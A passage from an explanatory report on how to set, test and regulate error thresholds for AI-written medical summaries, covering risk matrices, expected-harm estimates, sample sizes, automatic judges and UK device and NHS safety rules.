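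The choice of measure also mattered in a comparison of Dutch hospital discharge summaries. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries written by GPT-4o and by physicians. Both groups had a median total score of 14 out of 15, but both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries in routine care and only 85.3% of GPT-4o's.

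The older human baselines are unreliable. In the study by Moramarco and colleagues, the five doctors' agreement on the number of omissions was only 0.37, below the usual minimum of 0.67. A senior clinician re-examined two of the human notes and found that the "errors" in one were conditions that its writer had reasonably inferred. Asgari and colleagues relied on these figures when they claimed that their best prompts beat human note-takers. The near-tie between GPT-4 and doctors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters were all co-authors of the paper and correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90% of the time.

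Published medical papers can be a low standard for accuracy, and a model that matched them could still mislead many doctors. About 8% of the claims in these papers seriously misrepresented the study they cited, and the rate has not improved since the 1980s. If such errors were independent, a text with ten claims that cite studies would have a 57% chance of containing at least one serious misrepresentation.

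Many clinicians want AI to do better than people. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered specialties such as radiology and dermatology, 64.1% wanted AI to outperform the average specialist at screening, and 80.1% wanted it to do so when helping with diagnosis. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled 44 staff at a Danish radiology department in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* The staff would accept errors in 11.3% of knee X-ray reports by people but only 6.8% of those by AI.

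Part of this may be distrust of machines, which some patients do not share. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, patients ranked hypothetical eye services and cared much more about the error rate and a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. Lenskjold and colleagues themselves conclude that AI need not always perform better than people if it meets reasonable standards and helps departments that are short of staff.

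A better reason to demand more than parity is that equal error rates can produce unequal harm, since doctors who have all read the same faulty summary are unlikely to correct one another. But a developer who finds a shared error can correct it for every future reader. A parity test should therefore compare how many errors there are, how severe they are, how many readers notice them and how quickly someone fixes them.

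### When nobody would have written a summary

Often nobody would have written the summary if the system had not, but comparing the system with a human writer assumes that someone would have. Shemtob and colleagues had to train their doctors to write such summaries because doctors do not normally write them before an appointment. Few clinicians have a colleague who will summarize a trial for them between appointments, and even fewer patients have someone who will.

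Requiring an AI summary to be as good as a careful specialist's can be too strict. Without the AI summary, a doctor might rely on memory, skim the abstract or leave the question unanswered, and a patient might read a news story. A summary somewhat worse than the specialist's could still improve their decisions. The same requirement can be too lenient if the doctor would otherwise have read the full trial report, because even a summary as good as most human ones might lead the doctor to miss the figures on bleeding.

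The fairest comparison is between the decisions people make with the tool and those they would make without it. NOHARM, the test based on doctors' questions to specialists, includes an extreme version of this comparison, with "do nothing" as the reference.

### A ceiling for each severity class

An overall error rate or quality score can look good while a few errors are very dangerous. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted consultation notes. Clinicians edited a median of only 9% of a note's text, but 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

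A developer can set a separate limit for each severity class so that a good average doesn't hide severe errors. For example, it might allow potentially fatal errors in at most one summary per million, errors that could cause a temporary injury in one per 10,000, and errors that could cause only inconvenience in one per 100.

Hospitals and regulators often set safety thresholds using a *risk matrix*, a table that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The World Health Organization uses such matrices for disease outbreaks and drinking water, according to *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* The matrix below comes from NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), a safety assessment of a new standard for children's health records in England. The rows are the NHS severity classes, and the columns show how likely the harm is.

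| Severity class | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The score determines what the organisation must do. Level 1 is acceptable. Level 2 is acceptable if reducing the risk further is impractical or would cost more than it is worth. Level 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. At level 4, the organisation must remove the hazard or add safeguards. Level 5 is unacceptable.

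NHS Digital defined its likelihood categories only in words, with "very low" meaning a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. Asgari and colleagues assigned percentages to these categories for AI-written notes. An error's likelihood is "very low" if it occurs in under 1% of notes, "medium" at 10% to 60% and "very high" above 90%.

The matrix's "very low" category, under 1%, is far too broad for a product used nationwide, though it may sound safe to a doctor who reads 25 notes. If people read 10 million summaries a year, an error in 0.9% of them appears 90,000 times and an error in one per million appears ten times. Both rates are "very low", so a developer could reduce a fatal error from 90,000 appearances a year to ten without changing its score.

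The result also depends on whether a team judges likelihood per summary or over a period such as a year. Suppose an error that could kill one patient appears in 0.1% of summaries. Its likelihood per summary is very low, which gives it a tolerable score of 2. But the error is almost certain to appear somewhere in 10 million summaries, so a team that considers whether it will happen this year could call its likelihood very high and give it an unacceptable score of 5.

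Some of these problems affect risk matrices in general. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also argued that the categories are a poor guide to spending on safety, and that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because the inputs are partly subjective.

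Risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. Decisions based on them can then be worse than random. Errors in medical summaries often follow that pattern. Suppose an error that could cause a severe but short-lived injury appears in 11% of summaries, and one that could kill appears in 0.9%. With the percentages that Asgari and colleagues use, the common error scores 3 and the deadly one scores 2. But if a death counts as much as 50 short-lived injuries, and readers act on both errors equally often, the deadly error does about four times as much harm in total.

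A better-designed risk matrix can help. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes one from the University of Cambridge with cells that get larger as the risk increases. Members of the public who used it to judge which of two risks was worse got 11 of 18 questions right, though guessing would give about nine. For medical summaries, narrower likelihood bands would probably help more. A developer could define the bands as one error in 100, in 10,000 and in a million summaries, and multiply each rate by the number of people who will read the summaries. The limits would still not account for what readers gain from the summaries.

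### A limit on expected net harm

A developer can also estimate how many injuries a system will cause and subtract the number it will prevent. The estimate follows an error from the summary to the patient:

expected harms = summaries read × rate of severe error × share not caught × share acted on × chance of injury

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show the method.

| Step | Assumption | Number remaining |
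|---|---|---|
| Summaries read in a year | 10 million | 10,000,000 |
| Summaries with a severe error | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Uncaught errors that someone acts on | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Actions that injure a patient | 0.05 | 50 |

The system would cause about 50 injuries a year, even though 99.9% of its summaries contain no severe error. Each share applies only to the errors left after the previous step. For example, if readers are most likely to act on the errors they find hardest to spot, the share acted on has to be estimated from uncaught errors, not all errors.

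The assumed error rate may be too low. Of ChatGPT-5.5's answers about respiratory problems, 3.3% had a major safety error, and the same calculation with that rate would give 1,650 injuries. This is not a forecast, because those answers were not trial summaries and their graders had their own definition of a major error.

The summaries also prevent harm. Suppose that one in every 100,000 prevents an injury, perhaps because a doctor learns about a side effect they would otherwise have missed. Ten million summaries would then prevent 100 injuries and cause 50, for a net reduction of 50. The system causes as many injuries as it prevents when the rate of severe error equals the injuries prevented per summary divided by the product of the other three shares, here 0.00001 / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.2%. A regulator that wanted the system to prevent at least two injuries for each one it caused would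 set the limit at half that rate, or 0.1%.

The method is weak because most of these numbers are unknown. If the error rate and the three shares were each twice as high as assumed, the system would cause 800 injuries instead of 50. If each were half as high, it would cause about three. Developers can still use the method to decide what to measure, since these quantities affect the number of injuries even under a rule that ignores them.

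A randomised trial can measure the net effect without estimating each step. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya with 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care. Half of them worked with a language model that commented on their notes and decisions. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial makes a large net harm unlikely but does not prove a benefit.

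Such a trial could not detect rare injuries. The researchers report that detecting modest changes in events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The 50 injuries in the worked example amount to five per million summaries, so even a trial of that size would miss them.

The Kenyan trial provides evidence about individual steps in the formula. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs from cases in which it raised its most serious alert, and judged 1.1% unsafe and another 3.1% somewhat unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, close to the 0.2 assumed above, and partly in another 57.3%. If they treat wrong advice the same way, the share of it they act on at least partly could be almost four times as high as assumed.

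Some studies of diagnosis directly count both the mistakes clinicians correct with an AI's help and the new ones they make. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and could revise each one after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 of their mistakes and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. A safety threshold based only on the 46 new mistakes would rule out a tool that made the group much more accurate.

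Counting net harm raises a moral problem, however, because the people a system injures are usually not the people it helps. A summary that leaves out "without kidney disease" might benefit thousands of readers and endanger the few who have the disease. A developer can calculate the net effect separately for each group at special risk and cap fatal errors regardless of the overall net effect. This gives up some overall benefit to avoid sacrificing a minority, which seems reasonable.

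### How the threshold moves with the reader and the use

The acceptable error rate depends on who reads the summary, what they do with it and what they would have done without it. The next table shows the same calculation for four invented cases.

| Reader and use | Not caught | Acted on | Chance of injury | Injuries prevented per million summaries | Break-even rate of severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
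| Doctor choosing a drug, with other sources to hand | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Doctor choosing a drug, with no time to look elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50 | 1% |
| Patient deciding alone whether to stop a drug | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.11% |
| Student reading for background | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.22% |

The patient needs a more accurate summary than the doctor because fewer of its errors will be noticed. The doctor with no time to look elsewhere can benefit from a less accurate one because this doctor's alternative is worse. The student rarely acts on the summary, so it causes few injuries but also prevents few, and the break-even rate is about the same as for the first doctor.

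*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simpler formula, in which the clinical error rate equals the user's reliance on the AI multiplied by the share of its answers that are wrong. Reliance rises with task difficulty and falls with the user's experience. To keep errors below 10%, the AI would have to be right at least 89% of the time for a novice doing a difficult task. The same equations give about 81% for a nurse with ten years' experience doing an easy task.

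The direction of that difference is plausible, but the numbers should not be used as standards. Tajima calibrated the effect of accuracy on reliance with data from laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and set the effects of experience and difficulty by judgement. The basic formula also assumes that people who ignore the AI are always right. Tajima's extended version includes the mistakes these people make on their own, so it comes closer to calculating net harm.

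The rate of unsafe answers depends on what the AI is used for. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They rated 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms and medical conditions as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of conversations about general health information. A developer who tested only general questions would therefore greatly underestimate the danger to people who ask about their own illness.

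The high-risk share also rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the researchers took into account what users had revealed in earlier conversations. Fitness advice had been rated among the safest uses but was now among the riskiest, because an exercise that suits most people can injure someone who has just had surgery. A language model did the scoring, and many of the conversations involved old versions of ChatGPT, so the differences between uses are more informative than the rates. These differences are a reason to set separate limits on trial summaries for readers with conditions that the trial excluded.

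### Reducing risk as far as is practicable

A fixed limit allows a developer to stop improving a system once it passes. The alternative is to require every practicable reduction in risk, even below the limit. Levels 2 and 3 of the NHS matrix work this way, because the organisation may accept those risks only after considering whether it could reduce them further.

Suppose a second model could check each of the 10 million summaries in the worked example for four US cents, the average cost of the language model per patient in the Kenyan trial. The checks would cost $400,000 a year. If they removed half of the severe errors and introduced no new ones, they would prevent 25 injuries a year, at a cost of $16,000 per injury prevented. If those injuries were major bleeds, a company would struggle to argue that the checks were impractical. If the checks prevented only one injury a year, the case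 for them would be much weaker.

"Practicable" has no fixed meaning, and the organisation that would have to pay for an improvement often decides whether it is worthwhile. The safety assessment of the children's record standard shows how this can go wrong. NHS Digital identified seven hazards, and three still scored 3 after it had added safeguards. One of the three was that staff might misidentify a child and give them treatment meant for another. The assessment accepts this risk because its score could not fall any further, since the severity could not be reduced and the likelihood was already at the framework's lowest level.

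That argument depends on how the matrix scores hazards, not on the risk to children. "Very low" is the lowest likelihood in the matrix, so a catastrophic hazard always scores at least 3, even if another safeguard would make it a hundred times rarer. The third remaining hazard, that services might not adopt the standard, has a better justification because the only realistic further step was a new law, which the report judged impractical.

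Outside reviewers could guard against weak excuses by asking the developer which improvements it considered, what each would cost and how many injuries each would prevent. A maximum level of risk is still necessary, because otherwise a developer could release a very dangerous system on the grounds that making it safer would be too expensive. Under the NHS matrix, cost does not justify leaving a risk at level 4 or 5.

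Combined with a ceiling, this approach can require much more than parity if improvements are easy to make. Asgari and colleagues eliminated 61 major omissions from a set of 25 notes, mainly by rewriting the prompt. Under a parity rule, a developer whose notes already matched doctors' notes could have left those omissions in place, but this approach would require removing them because rewriting a prompt takes very little work.

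## Testing whether a system meets a threshold

A developer has to show that a system meets its chosen safety threshold. This is hardest for severe errors, because they are rare and a test that finds none may have been too small to catch them.

### How little a clean test proves

When Asgari and colleagues improved their instructions for one note format, major omissions disappeared from the 25 notes they checked. Finding none in 25 notes is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate up to about 11%. If 11.3% of all such notes contained a major omission, each note would have an 88.7% chance of having none, and the chance that 25 independent notes all had none would be 0.887²⁵, or about 5%.

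If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Above about 30 tests, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers catch only half of the errors in the summaries, the bound doubles.

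The next table shows how many clean tests each limit requires. The hours are based on the assumption that an expert needs ten minutes to compare a summary with its trial report.

| Highest acceptable rate | Clean tests needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 500,000 |

No developer will pay experts to read three million summaries. Showing that a system meets a limit of one fatal error per million therefore requires other evidence, such as proof that software blocks any dose that is not in the trial report.

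Published tests are often very small by this standard. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* reports no factual errors in 24 answers by GPT-5.4 Thinking and one in 24 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The upper bounds on their error rates are about 12% and 18%, so the test is too small to show which model is safer.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good systems. Suppose the limit is one severe error per 1,000 summaries and a system averages only 0.3. It has a 41% chance of producing 3,000 summaries without a severe error. A test of 10,000 summaries that allows up to four severe errors is no more likely to pass a system that exceeds the limit, but it would pass this one 82% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of summaries and the number of errors allowed before testing, as *A primer on evaluation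 methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends for sample sizes. Otherwise, a developer whose system fails can keep adding summaries until the result looks acceptable.

### When errors cluster

The formula assumes independent tests, but errors tend to recur with the same source or topic. In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, Eroğlu and Eroğlu (2026) got their clean result for GPT-5.3 by putting 60 invented cases of abnormal cervical screening to it three times each, with guideline instructions in the prompt. Counting the 180 answers as independent tests would give an upper bound of 1.7%. But a model that handles a case correctly once will probably do so again, so the researchers counted only 60, which gives 4.9%. (They reported 6% because they used a slightly more cautious formula.)

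The *design effect* measures how much clustering reduces the information a test provides. It is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of tests per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, runs from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a developer tests 30,000 summaries, 100 for each of 300 trials, and the ICC is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the test provides about as much information as 2,750 independent summaries. If the developer finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000. Testing summaries of more trials would add much more information than testing more summaries of the same trials.

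A test that finds no errors gives no data for estimating the ICC. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* therefore calculates the bound for ICC values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Testers of medical summaries could do the same, or count each trial once.

The difficulty of the cases also affects the results, as it did in the tests of AI scribes. Across the three models that Eroğlu and Eroğlu tested, unsafe major errors rose from 3.1% of answers in simple cases to 29% in complex ones.

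### Correcting the counts of automatic judges

Developers can reduce the reading with an *automatic judge*, a language model that scores other models' summaries. The judge's own mistakes distort the count. Its *sensitivity* is the share of wrong summaries that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable summaries that it passes. The summaries it flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

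flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automatic judges.

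Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 2.5% of summaries. The true error rate is (0.025 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.005/0.88, or about 0.57%. Among 10,000 summaries, about 57 are wrong and the judge flags 51 of them. It also flags about 199 of the 9,943 acceptable ones, so about four out of five flags are false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 0.985, the true rate would be 1.1%, and if it were 0.975, the true rate would be zero. Experts would have to check about 3,000 acceptable summaries to measure a specificity of about 0.98 to within half a percentage point. A developer would need the same number to show, without using a judge, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, so the correction may save no expert time when errors are rare.

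Having experts read everything the judge flags is more efficient. In the example, they would read 250 summaries and confirm 51 errors. Dividing 51 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimate of about 57 errors, which no longer depends on the judge's specificity.

The sensitivity still matters, and it can be very low for omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single flaw. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The judges had to answer without extended reasoning, which may have made them less accurate.

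Detection improved when a judge first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One such method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. If experts confirmed none of its flags in a test of 3,000 notes, the upper bound on the share of notes with an omission would be about 0.4%, four times as high as if experts had read every note and missed nothing. Testers cannot calculate this bound without a measured sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that had reported a failure rate of 0% for software handling customer transactions.

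Language-model judges can do well on a narrower task. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), models that checked hospital discharge summaries for a set of key facts agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as a single physician did. Judges of trial summaries would probably also be more reliable if they were given the short list of critical facts that human graders could use for each trial.

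A judge's accuracy can also change with the system it is judging. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that told four models to list missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without it. When GPT-5.4-nano judged the answers, the share that were unsafe and overconfident fell by 24.6 percentage points, from 49.3% to 24.7%. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the fall was only 13.1 points.

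Three physicians then rated a sample of answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but had passed only 55% of the safe ones. Putting this specificity of 0.55 into the formula gives an impossible true rate of −37%, because a judge that wrongly flags 45% of safe answers would have flagged more than 24.7% of the answers to the new prompt. Its specificity must therefore have been higher for those answers.

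A negative rate is obviously wrong, but other errors are harder to notice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one model's correction to another can produce a plausible result that ranks the two in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. Developers therefore need to measure a judge's accuracy separately for each system they compare.

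### Accuracy and dangerous errors in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether developers can rely on overall accuracy instead of searching for severe errors. The researchers gave 34 models 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A model made a high-risk error if it chose a wrong option that a radiologist had marked in advance as plausibly leading to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. Such an error was "dangerously overconfident" if the model also gave much the same answer each time it was asked.

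| What the models received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Clean evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Several steps of searching and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
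| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence, a short explanation written by a radiologist who knew the right answer and typically two sentences long, cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. No real product could supply evidence this good, so the result shows how much safer models could be with ideal sources but doesn't measure how safe they are with a search tool.

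In every condition, between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk, so a large gain in accuracy brought a large gain in safety. Accuracy and safety therefore diverged less than the paper's title suggests. However, accuracy was a poor guide to the smaller differences between the realistic search methods a developer usually has to choose from. For example, moving from one search to several steps raised accuracy by 2.1 points but also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points and dangerously overconfident errors by 2.3 points.

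The test condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for 8%. The artificial clean-evidence conditions probably contribute much of that 45%, but developers still can't learn much about a product that combines a model with a search system by testing the model alone. They need to test the whole product as readers will use it.

Fifteen of the 200 questions produced almost half of all high-risk errors, and all 34 models got the hardest one wrong. A test that happened to leave out those fifteen would have made every system look much safer.

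The test used questions rather than summaries, and the error rates depend on who labels the options. A second radiologist agreed with the first about whether an option was high-risk in only 59.8% of cases. Comparisons between the six conditions are more reliable than the error rates because the same labels apply to all of them.

### Why a significant result may not generalise

A very large test can still give the wrong result if it relies on one judge. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether three models' answers to mental health questions changed with a patient's race, gender or writing style. They generated about 29,000 answers and used other models to check them for hallucinations, omissions and particular kinds of advice, such as a suggestion to see a doctor.

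The conclusions depended on which model judged the answers. OLMo's ratings showed that patients who wrote with few details got more suggestions to seek medical care than patients who wrote with many. Qwen's ratings of the same answers showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. Agreement between the judges was low, with an average kappa of 0.118.

Statistical significance did not prevent this because it accounts only for chance in the sample. If a judge tends to misread answers to short messages, having it grade 29,000 answers will give a precise result that still contains the bias. The same would happen if a judge of trial summaries always overlooked missing side effects.

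The judges were small, older models, and one, a Llama model, caused much of the disagreement by marking nearly every answer as advice to see a doctor. OLMo and Qwen agreed moderately on some kinds of advice. Newer judges probably agree more, though GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 had a kappa of only 0.19 in Afrasyab's study. No clinician rated the answers that Liu and colleagues collected, so nobody knows which judge was right.

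Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. This would show when a result depends on one judge, but judges can make the same mistake. When Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions. Only human experts can establish whether judges that agree are correct.

### What a test plan needs

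Test questions should come from real use, because invented ones may be easier or concern the wrong topics. A clinical search tool should be tested on a random sample of clinicians' questions in their original wording, including those that omit relevant details such as a patient's kidney disease. A system that writes published plain-language summaries should be tested on a random sample of the trials it will cover. If a product is new and has no users yet, the first questions could come from a supervised pilot or a public collection. Afrasyab used a public collection of 620 questions that physicians had asked during patient care.

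A random sample will contain few of the most dangerous questions, so the plan should add more of them. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, for example, used only 33 evaluations per model to test whether models recognised risks from treatment itself. Gemini 3 Pro failed 6.1% of them, but the confidence interval ran from 1.7% to 19.6%, which is too wide to be of much use.

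The extra questions will distort the overall rate of severe errors unless each group of questions is weighted by its share of real use. Suppose 5% of real questions concern drug doses or patients whom the trial excluded. A developer tests 1,000 of these and 1,000 ordinary questions, and finds 20 severe errors in the first group and two in the second. Adding the groups together gives 22 errors in 2,000 questions, or 1.1%. Weighting them gives 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.29%. The developer should report both the overall rate of 0.29% and the 2% rate for the first group, since the patients those questions concern face the higher rate.

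At least two experts should then judge each summary independently, without knowing which system wrote it or whether an automatic judge flagged it, and a third should settle disagreements. One expert is not enough because clinicians can disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from AI-written hospital summaries. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71. The experts should not be the people who wrote the answer key, as Eroğlu and Eroğlu were in their own test.

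The reviewers need checking too. Afrasyab had to discard one physician's ratings of 90 answers because the physician had labelled 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them. Including some summaries with known errors would expose careless reviewing and show what share of errors the reviewers catch.

Experts should read a random sample of the summaries that an automatic grader passed, as well as those it flagged. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2026), an oncologist reviewed the 78 of 1,664 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong, plus 38 pairs in which rewording the question had changed whether the answer was correct. This finds errors with little expert reading, but it would miss any wrong answer that the grader accepted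 under both wordings.

The developer has to retest after every change of model, prompt or source collection, because each can alter the error rate. Eroğlu and Eroğlu's guideline prompt raised the share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers without an unsafe major error from 80% to 98.9%. The prompt in Afrasyab's study made all four models less overconfident, but they also answered fewer of the questions that did contain enough information. GPT-5.5's correct diagnoses fell by only two percentage points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 75% to 17%. A developer who tested the prompt on GPT-5.5 and then switched to Gemini without retesting would have missed this drop. Wind and colleagues advise against recording a model upgrade as a safety improvement until someone has measured its effect.

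Each retest needs new questions, since developers will have fixed the errors that the old ones revealed. A small test can quickly show that a change has made a system much worse, but only a full-sized test can show that the system still meets a strict limit. Developers should also disclose every version they tested. If 20 versions all have an error rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%.

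## What current laws and standards require

No law in England, the United States or the European Union sets a maximum error rate for AI-written medical summaries. Most of these summaries also fall outside the medical device rules, which are the strictest, because whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker claims for it, not on the harm its errors could do. Developers therefore usually choose their own safety thresholds, and often nobody outside the company checks them.

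### When a summary is a medical device in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain. Under regulations from 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) applies this test to tools that record consultations and write documents from them. A tool that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Nor is a tool that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's electronic record, if its maker does not intend it to add anything that would influence the clinician's decisions.

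The same software becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A tool that suggests diagnoses is also a device, even with a disclaimer. Two products that make identical errors can be regulated differently because of how they are marketed, and a company can avoid regulation by claiming less about its product without reducing its errors. Regulating marketing claims still makes some sense, because they affect how much clinicians trust a tool.

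The NHS has changed its position on whether AI tools that summarise are medical devices. NHS England had earlier told hospitals that using generative AI to summarise could make a tool a "high functionality medical device", according to Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*. Few suppliers seem to have agreed. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey from November 2025, found 118 AI scribes on offer to UK clinicians, of which only nine explicitly claimed to be devices of the lowest class. NHS England and the MHRA then confirmed in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that some products that only transcribe and summarise are not devices.

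The MHRA also accepts that decision support software may fall outside the rules if it only gives reference information to a professional. A tool that recommends a treatment may be a device, in which case the evidence it needs depends on its class. Makers of Class I devices declare their own compliance, while Class IIa devices, which include software that supplies "decisive information" for a diagnosis, need certification from an outside body. Makers of both must monitor their products and report serious incidents. The guidance gives no numerical error limit for either class.

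These rules may soon change. In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA published 44 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The commission was concerned that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices whose risks nobody understands well, as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on updates to AI devices by December 2026. In 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and which class they belong in, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

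### Hazard logs and safety cases in the NHS

England's separate safety standards cover many AI-written summaries that medical device law does not. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. A hospital AI scribe must meet both standards whether or not it is a medical device, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Some software devices are exempt, such as the software in an insulin pump and standalone products that are not part of a health IT system (Shahidipour, *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, 2026).

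The manufacturer keeps a *hazard log*, a list of the ways its product could harm patients, with the cause, risk and safeguards for each. This invented entry is for a tool that summarises hospital records.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary leaves out a penicillin allergy |
| Cause | The model drops the allergy while condensing a long record |
| Possible harm | A doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient dies |
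| Risk before safeguards | Major severity, low likelihood: 3 on the NHS matrix |
| Manufacturer's safeguard | Software copies the allergy list into every summary without using the model |
| Safeguard passed to the hospital | Staff check the record for allergies before prescribing |
| Risk after safeguards | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 |

The manufacturer then writes a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A *clinical safety officer*, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and approves the work. The hospital receives the manufacturer's safety case report and repeats the process for its own setting under DCB0160. It might find that its allergy list is in a separate system that the tool cannot read.

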